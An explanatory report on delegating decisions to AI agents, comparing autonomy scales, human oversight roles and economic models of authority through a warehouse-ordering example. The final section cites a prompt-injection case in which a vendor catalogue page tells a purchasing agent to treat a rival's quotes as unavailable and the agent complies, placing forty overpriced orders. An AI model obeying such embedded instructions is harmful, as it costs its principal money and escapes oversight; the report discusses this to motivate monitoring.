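# Delegating decisions from people to autonomous AI agents

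## What separates an AI agent that decides from software that only analyses?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a database query, a web browser or an ordering system. The model is now usually a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in answer to instructions. An analytic system can contain the same model, but it only forecasts, classifies or ranks, and leaves every action to a person or another program. Companies have long used analytic systems to help managers decide. With agents, they must also choose which decisions the software may make without a manager.

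The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the 1970s, when computer scientists took up the term, and find that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises the user's absence. Anthropic's definition depends on the model directing its own steps and use of tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an AI agent, a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents working on complex goals over long periods. All of these definitions involve getting something done.

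### One warehouse, three designs

Suppose a warehouse has 400 pump seals left and ships about 50 a day, so it will run out in eight days. Its usual supplier takes ten days to deliver. A second supplier takes four days but charges more.

In the first design, the software forecasts the shortage and warns the purchasing manager. In the second, it also ranks the suppliers, putting the faster one first, and the manager picks one and places the order. In the third, the software is an agent. It has an instruction to keep the seal in stock, access to the stock database and a login for the ordering system, and it places the order itself. The manager may find out from a message afterwards.

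*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) usefully distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, terms it presents as its own working vocabulary. Software that forecasts stops after prediction, and software that ranks options stops after recommendation and leaves the rest to a manager, while an AI agent carries out all four steps.

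Software can also make purchases without a person or any AI. A simple reorder rule, for example, buys 600 seals from the usual supplier whenever stock falls below 500. But a person chose the supplier, the quantity and the trigger when writing the rule. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes traditional automation, which follows workflows that its developers fixed in advance, from an agent, which can generate and change its tasks as it runs. The reorder rule would keep buying from the ten-day supplier, whereas an agent might detect that ten days is too long.

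### The agent's cycle

How it could "notice" anything is less mysterious than it sounds. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, passes text to the model and acts on the text that comes back. For the pump seal, one pass through the cycle might go like this:

1. **Observe.** The harness gives the model its instruction, a description of the available tools and the latest stock figure of 400.
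2. **Plan.** The model produces text that lays out the next steps: get a delivery time, then order.
3. **Call a tool.** The model produces a request in a fixed format, with the name of the tool (a supplier quote) and the details (the part number, 600 units).
4. **Read the result.** The harness runs the request and adds the answer, "ten days", to the text that the model will receive next.
5. **Revise the plan.** Working from this longer text, the model drops the usual supplier and requests a quote from the faster one.

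The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns a single reply, so someone who reads only the replies sees only the end of the process. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, do not count a system without such a loop as an AI agent. They acknowledge that chess engines and rule-based automation also loop, and say that LLM agents are new in how many different kinds of task they can take on.

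In this cycle, a decision becomes an action between steps 3 and 4. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, explains, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, and other code runs it. Until that code runs, "order 600 seals from the second supplier" is only text on a server, but afterwards the supplier has an order and expects payment.

A company can add a check between the model's call to a tool and the tool running. According to Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)*, the ready-made loop runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and developers who want a person to approve calls should write the loop by hand. So the same model with the same tools either places the order at once or waits for the manager's approval, depending on the code around it. The customer does not always control this step, though. Some tools, including web search and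 code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the customer's program usually sees those calls only after they have run.

### Six terms that come apart

People often speak of a "more autonomous" or "more powerful" agent as if these were one quality. At least six are in play.

| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well a system performs a task | It forecasts demand accurately and picks sensible suppliers |
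| Agency | The range of actions a system can take, which depends largely on its tools and access | It can read stock levels, request quotes and submit orders |
| Permission | What the surrounding software lets the agent do in a given case | The ordering system rejects anything above €5,000 |
| Autonomy | The extent to which designers have a system operate without its user's involvement | It orders overnight with nobody there |
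| Authority | The right to settle what will be done, within stated limits, without asking anyone first | Company policy lets it reorder existing parts from approved suppliers |
| Responsibility | The duty to see a task done properly and to answer for the result (accountability is the answering part) | The purchasing manager has to explain a bad order |

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use two examples to distinguish agency from autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. Another agent may have many tools and do very well on tests, yet have low autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. In their view, developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and its autonomy need not rise with its capability.

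The beer distribution game simulates a supply chain in which each firm orders stock from the firm above it. Trumpler and colleagues scored the autonomy of the agents running the firms and compared the scores with costs. The link was weak and depended on a firm's position in the chain. More autonomy helped firms further from the customer and hurt those nearer the customer. One simulated game is limited evidence for a general claim, but it counts against treating autonomy as a sign of quality.

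Agency is also distinct from capability. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of official definitions, argues that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, whereas a smaller, older model running in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. The paper also denies that autonomy comes in degrees, defining it as the switch from a single answer to a continuous loop. This seems a good description of agency but not of autonomy. Someone still has to choose whether the loop pauses at every order, at large orders or never, and those choices differ by degree, which is why researchers have proposed numbered scales for them.

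Permission and authority are easy to confuse because in a well-run system they match. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats authority as the institutional side of agency and gives the example of a police officer, who has the authority to make arrests. Many other people are strong enough to hold a suspect but lack that authority. Suppose warehouse policy caps the agent at €5,000 per order, but somebody entered the limit as €50,000 in the ordering system. The agent then has permission to place a €20,000 order, because the software will let it through, but no authority to do so. The reverse happens when an agent has the authority to reorder but its password has expired.

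A rival definition would change how the table classifies agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous only if nobody keeps authority over it. If an owner can revoke or override its goals, it is a delegated agent, however long it runs unattended. This definition captures something important about control, but nearly every commercial agent has an owner who can switch it off. It would therefore usually put an agent that asks before each order in the same category as one that places orders all night without asking.

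A more basic objection is that software has no agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, and that AI systems get their purposes from outside. On this view, talk of independent agents only diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy the systems. The objection has some force against Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. It has much less force if agency means the range of actions a system can take, since one can test whether a program can submit an order without settling anything about its inner life. Reid and colleagues avoid the objection in a similar way, by saying that a system "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if they came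 from a human. The concern about responsibility remains under either definition, because being able to place an order does not make an agent able to answer for it.

### Delegation is more than a list of subtasks

An agent given the goal "keep the seal in stock" will typically break it into parts: check stock, compare suppliers, order. Engineers call this task decomposition. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), argues that delegating involves more than handing over these parts. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and provides mechanisms for trust between the parties.

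The list of subtasks for the pump seal leaves most of this open. It includes no spending limit, no indication of whether the manager cares more about price or about never running out, and no rule for who pays to return the seals if 600 of the wrong kind arrive. If the manager does not decide these things when delegating the purchase, the agent and the ordering system will settle them by default.

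Agents can receive very different amounts of authority. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, where the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task ("order 600 seals from the second supplier"), from open-ended delegation, where it has the authority to break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals ("keep this part in stock"). An agent may also delegate work itself, for instance by passing the price comparison to a second agent. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter limits on actions with low reversibility, meaning that their effects are hard or costly to undo. For example, an order that the supplier has already shipped is harder to undo than a draft order.

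The definition's transfer of accountability is hard to apply to software. A human buyer who orders the wrong part may lose a bonus or a job, but an agent has neither. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, draws on organisation theory for a more cautious definition that fits AI agents better, in which delegation redistributes responsibility but does not remove it. The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, grants discretion within set limits and can still suspend, change or revoke it. A company that gives its agent the right to buy seals therefore hands over the duty of buying them but takes on a new duty to supervise the purchases.

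### In, on and out of the loop

While an agent acts, a person can be "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". An early and influential source for these phrases is Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorted robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input.

An AI agent that orders stock for a warehouse can work under three kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, each order waits until the manager approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends orders while the manager watches and can cancel them. With a human out of the loop, the agent sends orders without anyone approving them or watching as they happen. The same agent can work under all three arrangements at once. It might check stock levels unobserved, place small repeat orders while the manager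 watches, and wait for approval before buying from a new supplier.

The labels describe a person's formal role, which may differ from the control they have in practice. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but thought that an operator who merely rubber-stamps an attack provides no effective oversight. Similarly, a manager who has ten seconds to cancel each order is formally on the loop but cannot supervise effectively.

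### If a ranking already steers the choice

Rubber-stamping is also a problem in the second warehouse design. Suppose the manager has sixty parts to reorder before lunch and takes the top supplier every time. Her name is on each order, but the ranking has in effect determined the choice. Cases like this are why economists distinguish the formal right to decide from effective control over the outcome. If people use rankings this way, software that "only analyses" has been making decisions for years.

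The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case doubted this, since in practice the score normally determined whether and how the lender would contract with the person. It also saw a gap in protection, because if the score was not a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain it, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

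The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, in which a poor score almost always leads to a refusal. So whether a score counts as a decision could depend on whether the lender simply follows it or weighs it against other evidence.

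The objection therefore shows that analytic systems influence the choice, but the three warehouse designs still differ. If the manager falls ill, the ranking stays on her screen and no seals arrive, while an agent that needs no approval goes on ordering, rightly or wrongly. An agent also builds each step on the result of the last, so a wrong stock figure can lead to a wrong quantity, a wrong quote and a signed order before anyone has looked. With a ranking, a person has to act on the error before it reaches the supplier, though that person may not check it carefully.

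The hardest case to classify is an agent that waits for approval from a manager who approves everything. Until she approves it, the agent's order is only a recommendation, so the software is closer to the second design than to the third. How much it differs from an unattended agent depends on whether she reads what she approves, which experiments can test.

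## How are levels of autonomy defined?

An agent that waits for the manager's approval has less autonomy than one that orders seals overnight, and researchers have spent almost fifty years trying to put numbers on such differences. They began with underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person at the surface and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle that searches the seabed or recovers objects from it. Later researchers usually cite their ten levels in a condensed form:

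1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if they ask.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to.
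10. It decides and acts on everything and ignores the person.

From level 6 upwards, the computer acts unless someone stops it, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. The agent that waits for approval is at level 5, and the one that orders overnight and sends a message is at level 7. The simple reorder rule, which uses no AI, is also at level 7 or higher. A high level means that the person has little part in the decision, however simple or clever the software is.

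The scale fits forecasting software badly. A program that warns of a shortage eight days ahead does a good deal of work, but it offers no options, so it is rated level 1, the same as a manager counting boxes by hand. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) solved this by splitting a job into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The forecasting program scores high on gathering and analysing and low on choosing and acting. Software that also ranks suppliers gets a middling score for choosing, and an unattended agent scores high on all four. Software can also score high only on acting, as when a manager works out what to buy and from whom, and the software just sends the order and books the delivery.

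Parasuraman and colleagues meant this as a guide to what to automate and how far, because, they argued, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For instance, a manager who gets her stock figures from a screen stops walking along the shelves and may not notice that a box of seals has got wet.

### The driving levels and their copies

Most people who have heard of levels of autonomy know them from cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels in its standard J3016, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. At level 4, the car never needs a driver to take over, but it still drives itself only in conditions its maker specifies, such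 as a particular city in dry weather.

Many scales for AI agents copy the driving standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, reproduced in Lassiter and Bent's survey, ranges from a system that automates a single task to one that performs every task without oversight. Its fourth level applies only in certain circumstances, as in the driving standard. For medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on both driving and surgical robotics. A clinician confirms every decision at its level 1 and reviews the agent's outputs before any clinical action at level 2. The paper finds no current system that fully achieves level 3.

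In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues object that scales of this kind combine what a system can do with what its owner lets it do. The two go together for a robotaxi, since the operator gains little from a car that can drive itself but isn't allowed to. A purchasing agent, however, is still useful if it can order on its own but has to ask first, so a company needs a way to describe that arrangement.

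### What is left for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role the user still has at each. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant across the levels to show that a developer could build the same agent at any of them.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user controls | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | The user | The whole workflow; the agent acts only on request | The manager asks for one quote, then another, and decides each next step |
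| L2 Collaborator | Both | Can edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time | She compares suppliers while the agent drafts the order |
| L3 Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | She tells the agent that price matters more than speed this month |
| L4 Approver | The agent | Approves or rejects certain actions, and supplies missing passwords | She says yes or no to a finished order |
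| L5 Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | She reads the list of orders |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user at both. At L3 it asks an open question, such as how to weigh price against speed, so the manager's knowledge of the business can shape the order from the start. At L4 the agent has already made that tradeoff and asks her to confirm an order for 600 seals from the second supplier, so she can use her knowledge only to reject the order.

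The role names can be confusing. The user is the consultant at L3, but in an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce, the AI is the consultant at level 2. The PDF version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* rates OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, at L2, although "operator" is the user's role at L1.

At L5, the observer has an emergency off-switch but cannot give the agent any input or change its course. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale for public bodies and other regulated organisations, and allows the observer to intervene. In the warehouse, this observer could cancel one bad order instead of having to shut down purchasing for the night.

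### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit testing group, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, it would receive a certificate for the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in data attached to the agent.

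Certificates would help people who build multi-agent systems. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer it or find its errors. Certificates could also make AI companies' safety rules more precise. Many of these rules set thresholds by whether a model can finish a dangerous task alone, but Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once someone clicks "approve" carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

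Keeping the certificate current looks like the weak point, because a new tool or environment can invalidate it and companies change both often. The proposal allows faster renewal after minor updates, but somebody must decide which updates are minor, and a one-line code change, such as granting write access to a database, may matter more than a new model. The certificate also covers only the agent's behavior, so an L4 certificate would assure a supplier that the buying agent asks its manager before ordering, but not that the manager reads the question.

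### Splitting the number in two

Several scales from 2026 replace the single level with two. Zheng and colleagues grade capability from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognises patterns when someone calls it, a C3 agent completes tasks that people define, a C4 agent plans its own way to a goal, and a C5 agent could run an entire operation. A separate grade covers how much autonomy the company allows:

- **A1, "hands on":** the agent does one bounded task each time a person calls it.
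- **A2, "instructions on":** it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on":** it acts under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some way to limit the damage.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goal and the limits in advance and do not approve individual actions, even irreversible ones.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions under them.

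This adds a procedure for choosing a level of autonomy. Reviewers first grade the system's capability, which limits how much autonomy they can allow. Then they consider possible harm, reversibility and who would be accountable for a failure, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil applied the framework to two of its own systems. One repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers graded each of its component agents C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair. They limited the system to A3 because an unchecked repair can corrupt downstream data. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It is capable of C3 work but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size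 once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the framework manages risk effectively, but their evidence shows only that reviewers can apply the grades. It includes no error or accident figures from before or after the framework was applied.

Safin and Balta instead separate autonomy from agency, the range of actions open to the agent. Their autonomy levels are the adapted user roles, and they add five levels of agency:

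1. The agent works only on the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools.
3. It can read outside sources but change nothing.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

Reversibility is therefore separate from approval. The supplier's terms determine whether the warehouse can cancel an order, regardless of the manager's approval.

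The two scales distinguish an agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page (autonomy 5, agency 3) from one that completes a whole procurement process alone (autonomy 5, agency 5). Safin and Balta consider the second combination the hardest to deploy. They argue that the more independently an agent runs, the less it should be able to change, because people have fewer chances to correct it. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves, but the curves are not based on measurements.

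Scoring agency also takes judgement. One of their examples is an agent that sorts a public body's incoming mail and emails each item to the responsible unit. They give it agency level 4, partly because the human recipients can catch a wrong delivery. But nobody can unsend an email, and if it contains personal data, the harm may occur as soon as the wrong person opens it, so a reviewer could reasonably have given the agent level 5.

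*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also defines autonomy independently of permission to act, using a scale from A0 to A4. Agents at the top level may pass some of their authority to other agents, as the warehouse agent would if it let a second agent negotiate the price. The scale's labels conflict with ExxonMobil's. Here an A3 agent acts alone within set limits, which is close to ExxonMobil's A4, and an agent that must wait for approval is at A2. A contract that promised only "A3 autonomy" would therefore not specify whether anyone approves the orders.

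Levels can also be based on an agent's competence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in the study sent emails, ran commands on a computer and managed files by themselves, but were rated only level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner. On a scale based on the user's role, an agent that did all this without asking would be rated L4 or L5. "Level 2" may therefore refer to an agent that works closely with its user on the user-role scale, or to one that acts alone but cannot reliably tell when to defer on Mirsky's.

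### The warehouse agent on three scales

Suppose the warehouse runs the same agent under three arrangements. In each, the agent works out the quantity and picks the supplier, and only the manager's role changes.

| Arrangement | Ten levels of automation (1–10) | User roles (L1–L5) | Allowed autonomy (A1–A5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order waits until she approves it | 5 | L4 | A3 |
| The order goes out after an hour unless she cancels it | 6 | Between L4 and L5 | A3 |
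| The order goes out at once and she gets a message | 7 | L5 | A4 |

An agent that prepares an order and waits for a manager's approval ranks near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on user roles, but in the middle of the other two. Feng and colleagues consider the whole job, and the agent has done all the planning by the time the manager sees the order. Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 and ExxonMobil's A3 depend more on the moment of action, when the order can't go ahead without her approval.

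The one-hour delay is the hardest case to classify. On the ten-level scale, a chance to veto is one level above an approval. ExxonMobil's A3 covers both if the manager is actually supervising, but A4 would be more accurate if she is asleep for the hour. None of the user roles fits, because an L4 agent waits for an answer and an L5 user cannot stop a single order. This gap is awkward because "a human on the loop" usually means that the agent acts unless someone intervenes.

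An agent that orders parts immediately is at the highest level on the scale based on user roles, because the manager can only read its reports. On ExxonMobil's scale it would be A4, because she still set the goal and the limits. To reach A5, it would need something like the authority to decide which parts the warehouse should stock, under a general policy on costs. It is only at level 7 on the ten-level scale, because it must report every order. From level 8 to level 10, the manager gets less and less of this information. Neither newer scale has separate levels for how much the agent reports.

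The agent's other grades stay the same in all three rows. Its capability is about C4, and its agency is level 5, or level 4 if the supplier accepts free cancellations.

### What one number leaves out

Critics object that a single level hides which function someone has handed over, in which conditions, and with what possible harm. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports their point about functions with an experiment in which people ran a changing control task while a computer took over different parts of it. When the person and computer generated options together, they performed significantly worse than when either did so alone. Joint work would sit in the middle of a single scale from human to machine control, so one would expect middling results from it. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work and a better grasp of the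 situation, but performance improved only slightly.

Scoring each function separately describes such a system better but may not predict much. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations, and want research to move out of artificial settings.

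The criticism that an agent's level depends on conditions is right, but this problem is easier to fix. Safin and Balta's mail-sorting agent operates at autonomy level 5 when it is confident enough to send an item by itself, and at level 4 when it passes a doubtful item to an expert. It may switch between the two many times in a morning, so no single level describes it. But the driving standard already ties level 4 to stated conditions, and an autonomy certificate would name the environment. The fault lies mostly with people who quote the level without its conditions.

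Harm is the hardest factor to include in a level of autonomy. An agent that files photographs and an agent that pays suppliers can both be at L5. A separate scale for agency helps, but it gives a payment that is hard to undo the top grade whether the amount is €50 or €5 million. ExxonMobil assesses harm in a separate risk questionnaire. This seems better, because harm depends on the sums of money involved and on people's safety, and a level of autonomy includes neither.

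There is also some evidence on whether an agent's level of autonomy predicts the type of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted publicly documented incidents from 2016 to 2026 by type of failure, and those with highly autonomous agents fit the same types as the rest. This may be partly because the researchers built the types from a collection made up mostly of low-autonomy incidents. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The collection leaves out failures that happened entirely among agents, unless the consequences reached people.

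Defenders of levels reply that people need something short to agree on. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the driving levels as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. It uses the five user roles to help sort companies' agents by risk, and applies stricter controls at higher levels. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels and gave them nicknames like "eyes on" because, they say, lawyers and risk staff take part in these reviews, and people ignore a scheme they find too complicated.

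This is a good reason to have levels, but the driving levels work as a common language because carmakers and regulators share one standard. Agents have at least eight scales, counting only those described here, and two incompatible definitions of A3 appeared in 2026 alone. Until one scale becomes standard, a level is most useful at the start of a fuller description. A description such as "ExxonMobil scale A3; repeat orders up to €5,000 from approved suppliers; the manager can cancel until the goods ship" fits on one line and addresses most of the critics' objections.

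### Measuring autonomy apart from capability

A company that claims a level of autonomy for its agent should be able to show that the agent operates at that level, and testing how well the agent does its work is not enough to show this. Some researchers define autonomy by performance. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups agents' recorded clicks and other small actions into larger, goal-directed steps, grades how complex these are, and defines autonomy as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help. This is useful to know before handing over a task, but the definition makes a more skilful agent automatically more autonomous, even if its owner makes it ask before every order.

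Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which a user stands by to help and records each time they do. Suppose the pass mark is 95 correct orders out of 100. The agent first works alone and gets 88 right. In the next round the user may approve or reject its actions, as at L4, and it gets 93. Then the user also answers questions about preferences, as at L3, and it gets 96. The agent is rated L3 because that is the level with the least help at which it passed. An L1 rating takes five rounds when testing starts from no help, so testers may start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

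The test does not separate autonomy from capability as cleanly as its designers hope. If the developer switched to a better model that got 96 right alone, the rating would rise to L5 even though the rules about when to ask the user had not changed. The test does detect some design choices. For example, an agent that cannot submit an order without approval would get stuck in the round without a user. A fairer comparison would keep the model fixed and vary only the rules about when to ask.

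Testers can also read the agent's code to see where the agent must stop and wait for a person. This takes few resources and avoids the risks of running the agent, but Feng and colleagues note that it does not show how the agent and user interact in practice.

The human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent list under safety, is a simpler measure for a running system. It is the number of tasks in which a person stepped in, divided by the total number of tasks. If the manager steps in on 30 of 200 orders, the rate is 15%. A variant divides total interventions by the total steps the agent took, to account for task length.

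"Stepping in" includes routine approvals as well as corrections. An agent that must ask about every order therefore scores 100% even if the manager never changes one, and an agent that never asks can score 0% while half its orders are wrong. It would be better to count separately how often the agent stopped for an answer and how often a person changed the result. The number of stops is a fair measure of autonomy, while the number of changes depends on the agent's skill and how carefully the manager reviews its work.

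## When should the software decide, and when should it ask?

An autonomy level shows how much a company has delegated to an agent, but not whether delegating it was wise. Economists studied when to delegate long before AI agents existed, because a manager who cannot look into everything must also choose which decisions to leave to her employees.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

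Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects. Neither knows at first which ones are good, but each can spend effort on finding out. Some projects are so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. If the boss finds out, she picks the project that suits her best. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves whatever he proposes, because his favourite is still worth something to her and guessing could go badly wrong. In that case he has real authority, even though she keeps formal authority.

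Let E be the chance that the boss is well informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. B is her profit from her own favourite project, and α is the share of that profit she can expect from his. If she keeps formal authority, she can expect this much, before subtracting the cost of her own effort:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and falls back on her choice when he is not:

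e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B

Suppose a purchasing manager properly investigates 20% of orders (E), her buyer finds a good supplier 90% of the time (e), and his favourite supplier is worth 80% (α) as much to her as her own favourite, which is worth B. On average, she gets 0.776B per order if she keeps the final say and 0.74B if she gives it up. The difference is e·E·(1 − α)·B, so the right to overrule him is valuable only when both have investigated and still disagree. Even if she keeps that right, the buyer in effect decides 72% of the orders.

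Aghion and Tirole argue that the main reason for the manager to give up the final say is to encourage the buyer's initiative. People have less reason to investigate when their boss may overrule them. If the buyer found a good supplier every time once he had the final say, the manager would get 0.8B, more than she gets by keeping control, and she could also save her own effort.

Real authority can also shift without anyone changing the rules. A boss with too many subordinates or too little time to decide approves more proposals that she would have rejected if she had looked into them. The manager with sixty parts to reorder before lunch is in this position.

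### Advice, a free hand or a veto

A boss who knows less than her subordinate can ask for advice and decide herself, or she can let the subordinate decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating is better for her as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

For example, suppose the right quantity of seals is equally likely to be anything from 400 to 800. The buyer knows the right number and the manager does not, but the buyer likes full shelves and would order 50 too many. If he decides, the order is always off by 50. If she ignores him and orders 600, it is off by 100 on average. Asking him is of limited help, because he has a reason to exaggerate and she therefore has a reason to discount what he tells her. But if he wanted 150 too many, she would do better to order 600 herself.

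Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This suggests that adding an approval button can have a downside. The usual explanation is that an employee who expects a veto proposes what the boss will accept, so some of what he knows doesn't inform the decision.

What the expert chooses to find out also matters. In the model from *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the final say learns which action is best for himself and takes it.

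### How a reliable AI can weaken the person beside it

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their version, a company chooses whether an employee or the AI has the final say. The AI finds the company's best option with a fixed probability and at no extra cost, while the employee has to work to learn anything.

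If the AI has the final say, the employee's research matters only when the AI finds nothing. The more reliable the AI, the less reason he has to do any research, and Athey and colleagues worry that people will "fall asleep at the wheel". He works harder if he has the final say, because he can use what he learns to choose the option he prefers. But even then, a good AI gives him less reason to do research, because he can fall back on what it finds.

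As a result, a more reliable AI can leave the company worse off. In a simple version of the model, when the AI has authority, the employee's effort equals one minus the AI's reliability. Suppose his favourite option is again worth 80% of the company's best. With no AI, he finds it every time, and the company gets 0.8B. With an AI that succeeds half the time, he does half the research, so the company gets 0.5B from the AI and 0.2B from him, or 0.7B. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the company is as well off as without one. At 90%, the company gets about 0.91B, and the employee's lack of effort hardly matters.

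Below that range, a company might prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, or one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that he has a reason to find something better. Few companies are likely to do this on purpose. The model has no data behind it, and it optimistically assumes that the employee would always find the answer without an AI. But it gives a reason to expect people to check a good agent's work less carefully than a bad agent's.

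### A delegate with no career and no wage

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate gets a fixed wage and prefers some projects because they bring him perks, new skills, less work or a chance to show his ability. An AI agent gets none of these benefits. Its work also involves no effort, only the cost of running it, so it will request the same supplier quotes whether or not the manager can overrule it.

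This removes most of the argument from initiative. If the delegate's effort stays the same, the right to overrule is worth e·E·(1 − α)·B, which is never negative, so the manager has no reason to give up that right over software. But the argument from overload still fully applies. Looking into orders takes time, so she has a good reason not to use the right on every order.

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that even software without interests of its own makes decisions that diverge from its owner's, so α is not 1. This happens because the owner cannot write down the whole objective, the agent reads material that the owner never sees, and the owner sees results but not the steps that led to them. In their example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market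 price before the monthly review. A bonus would not have prevented this, so the remaining remedies are to monitor the agent and to limit what it can do.

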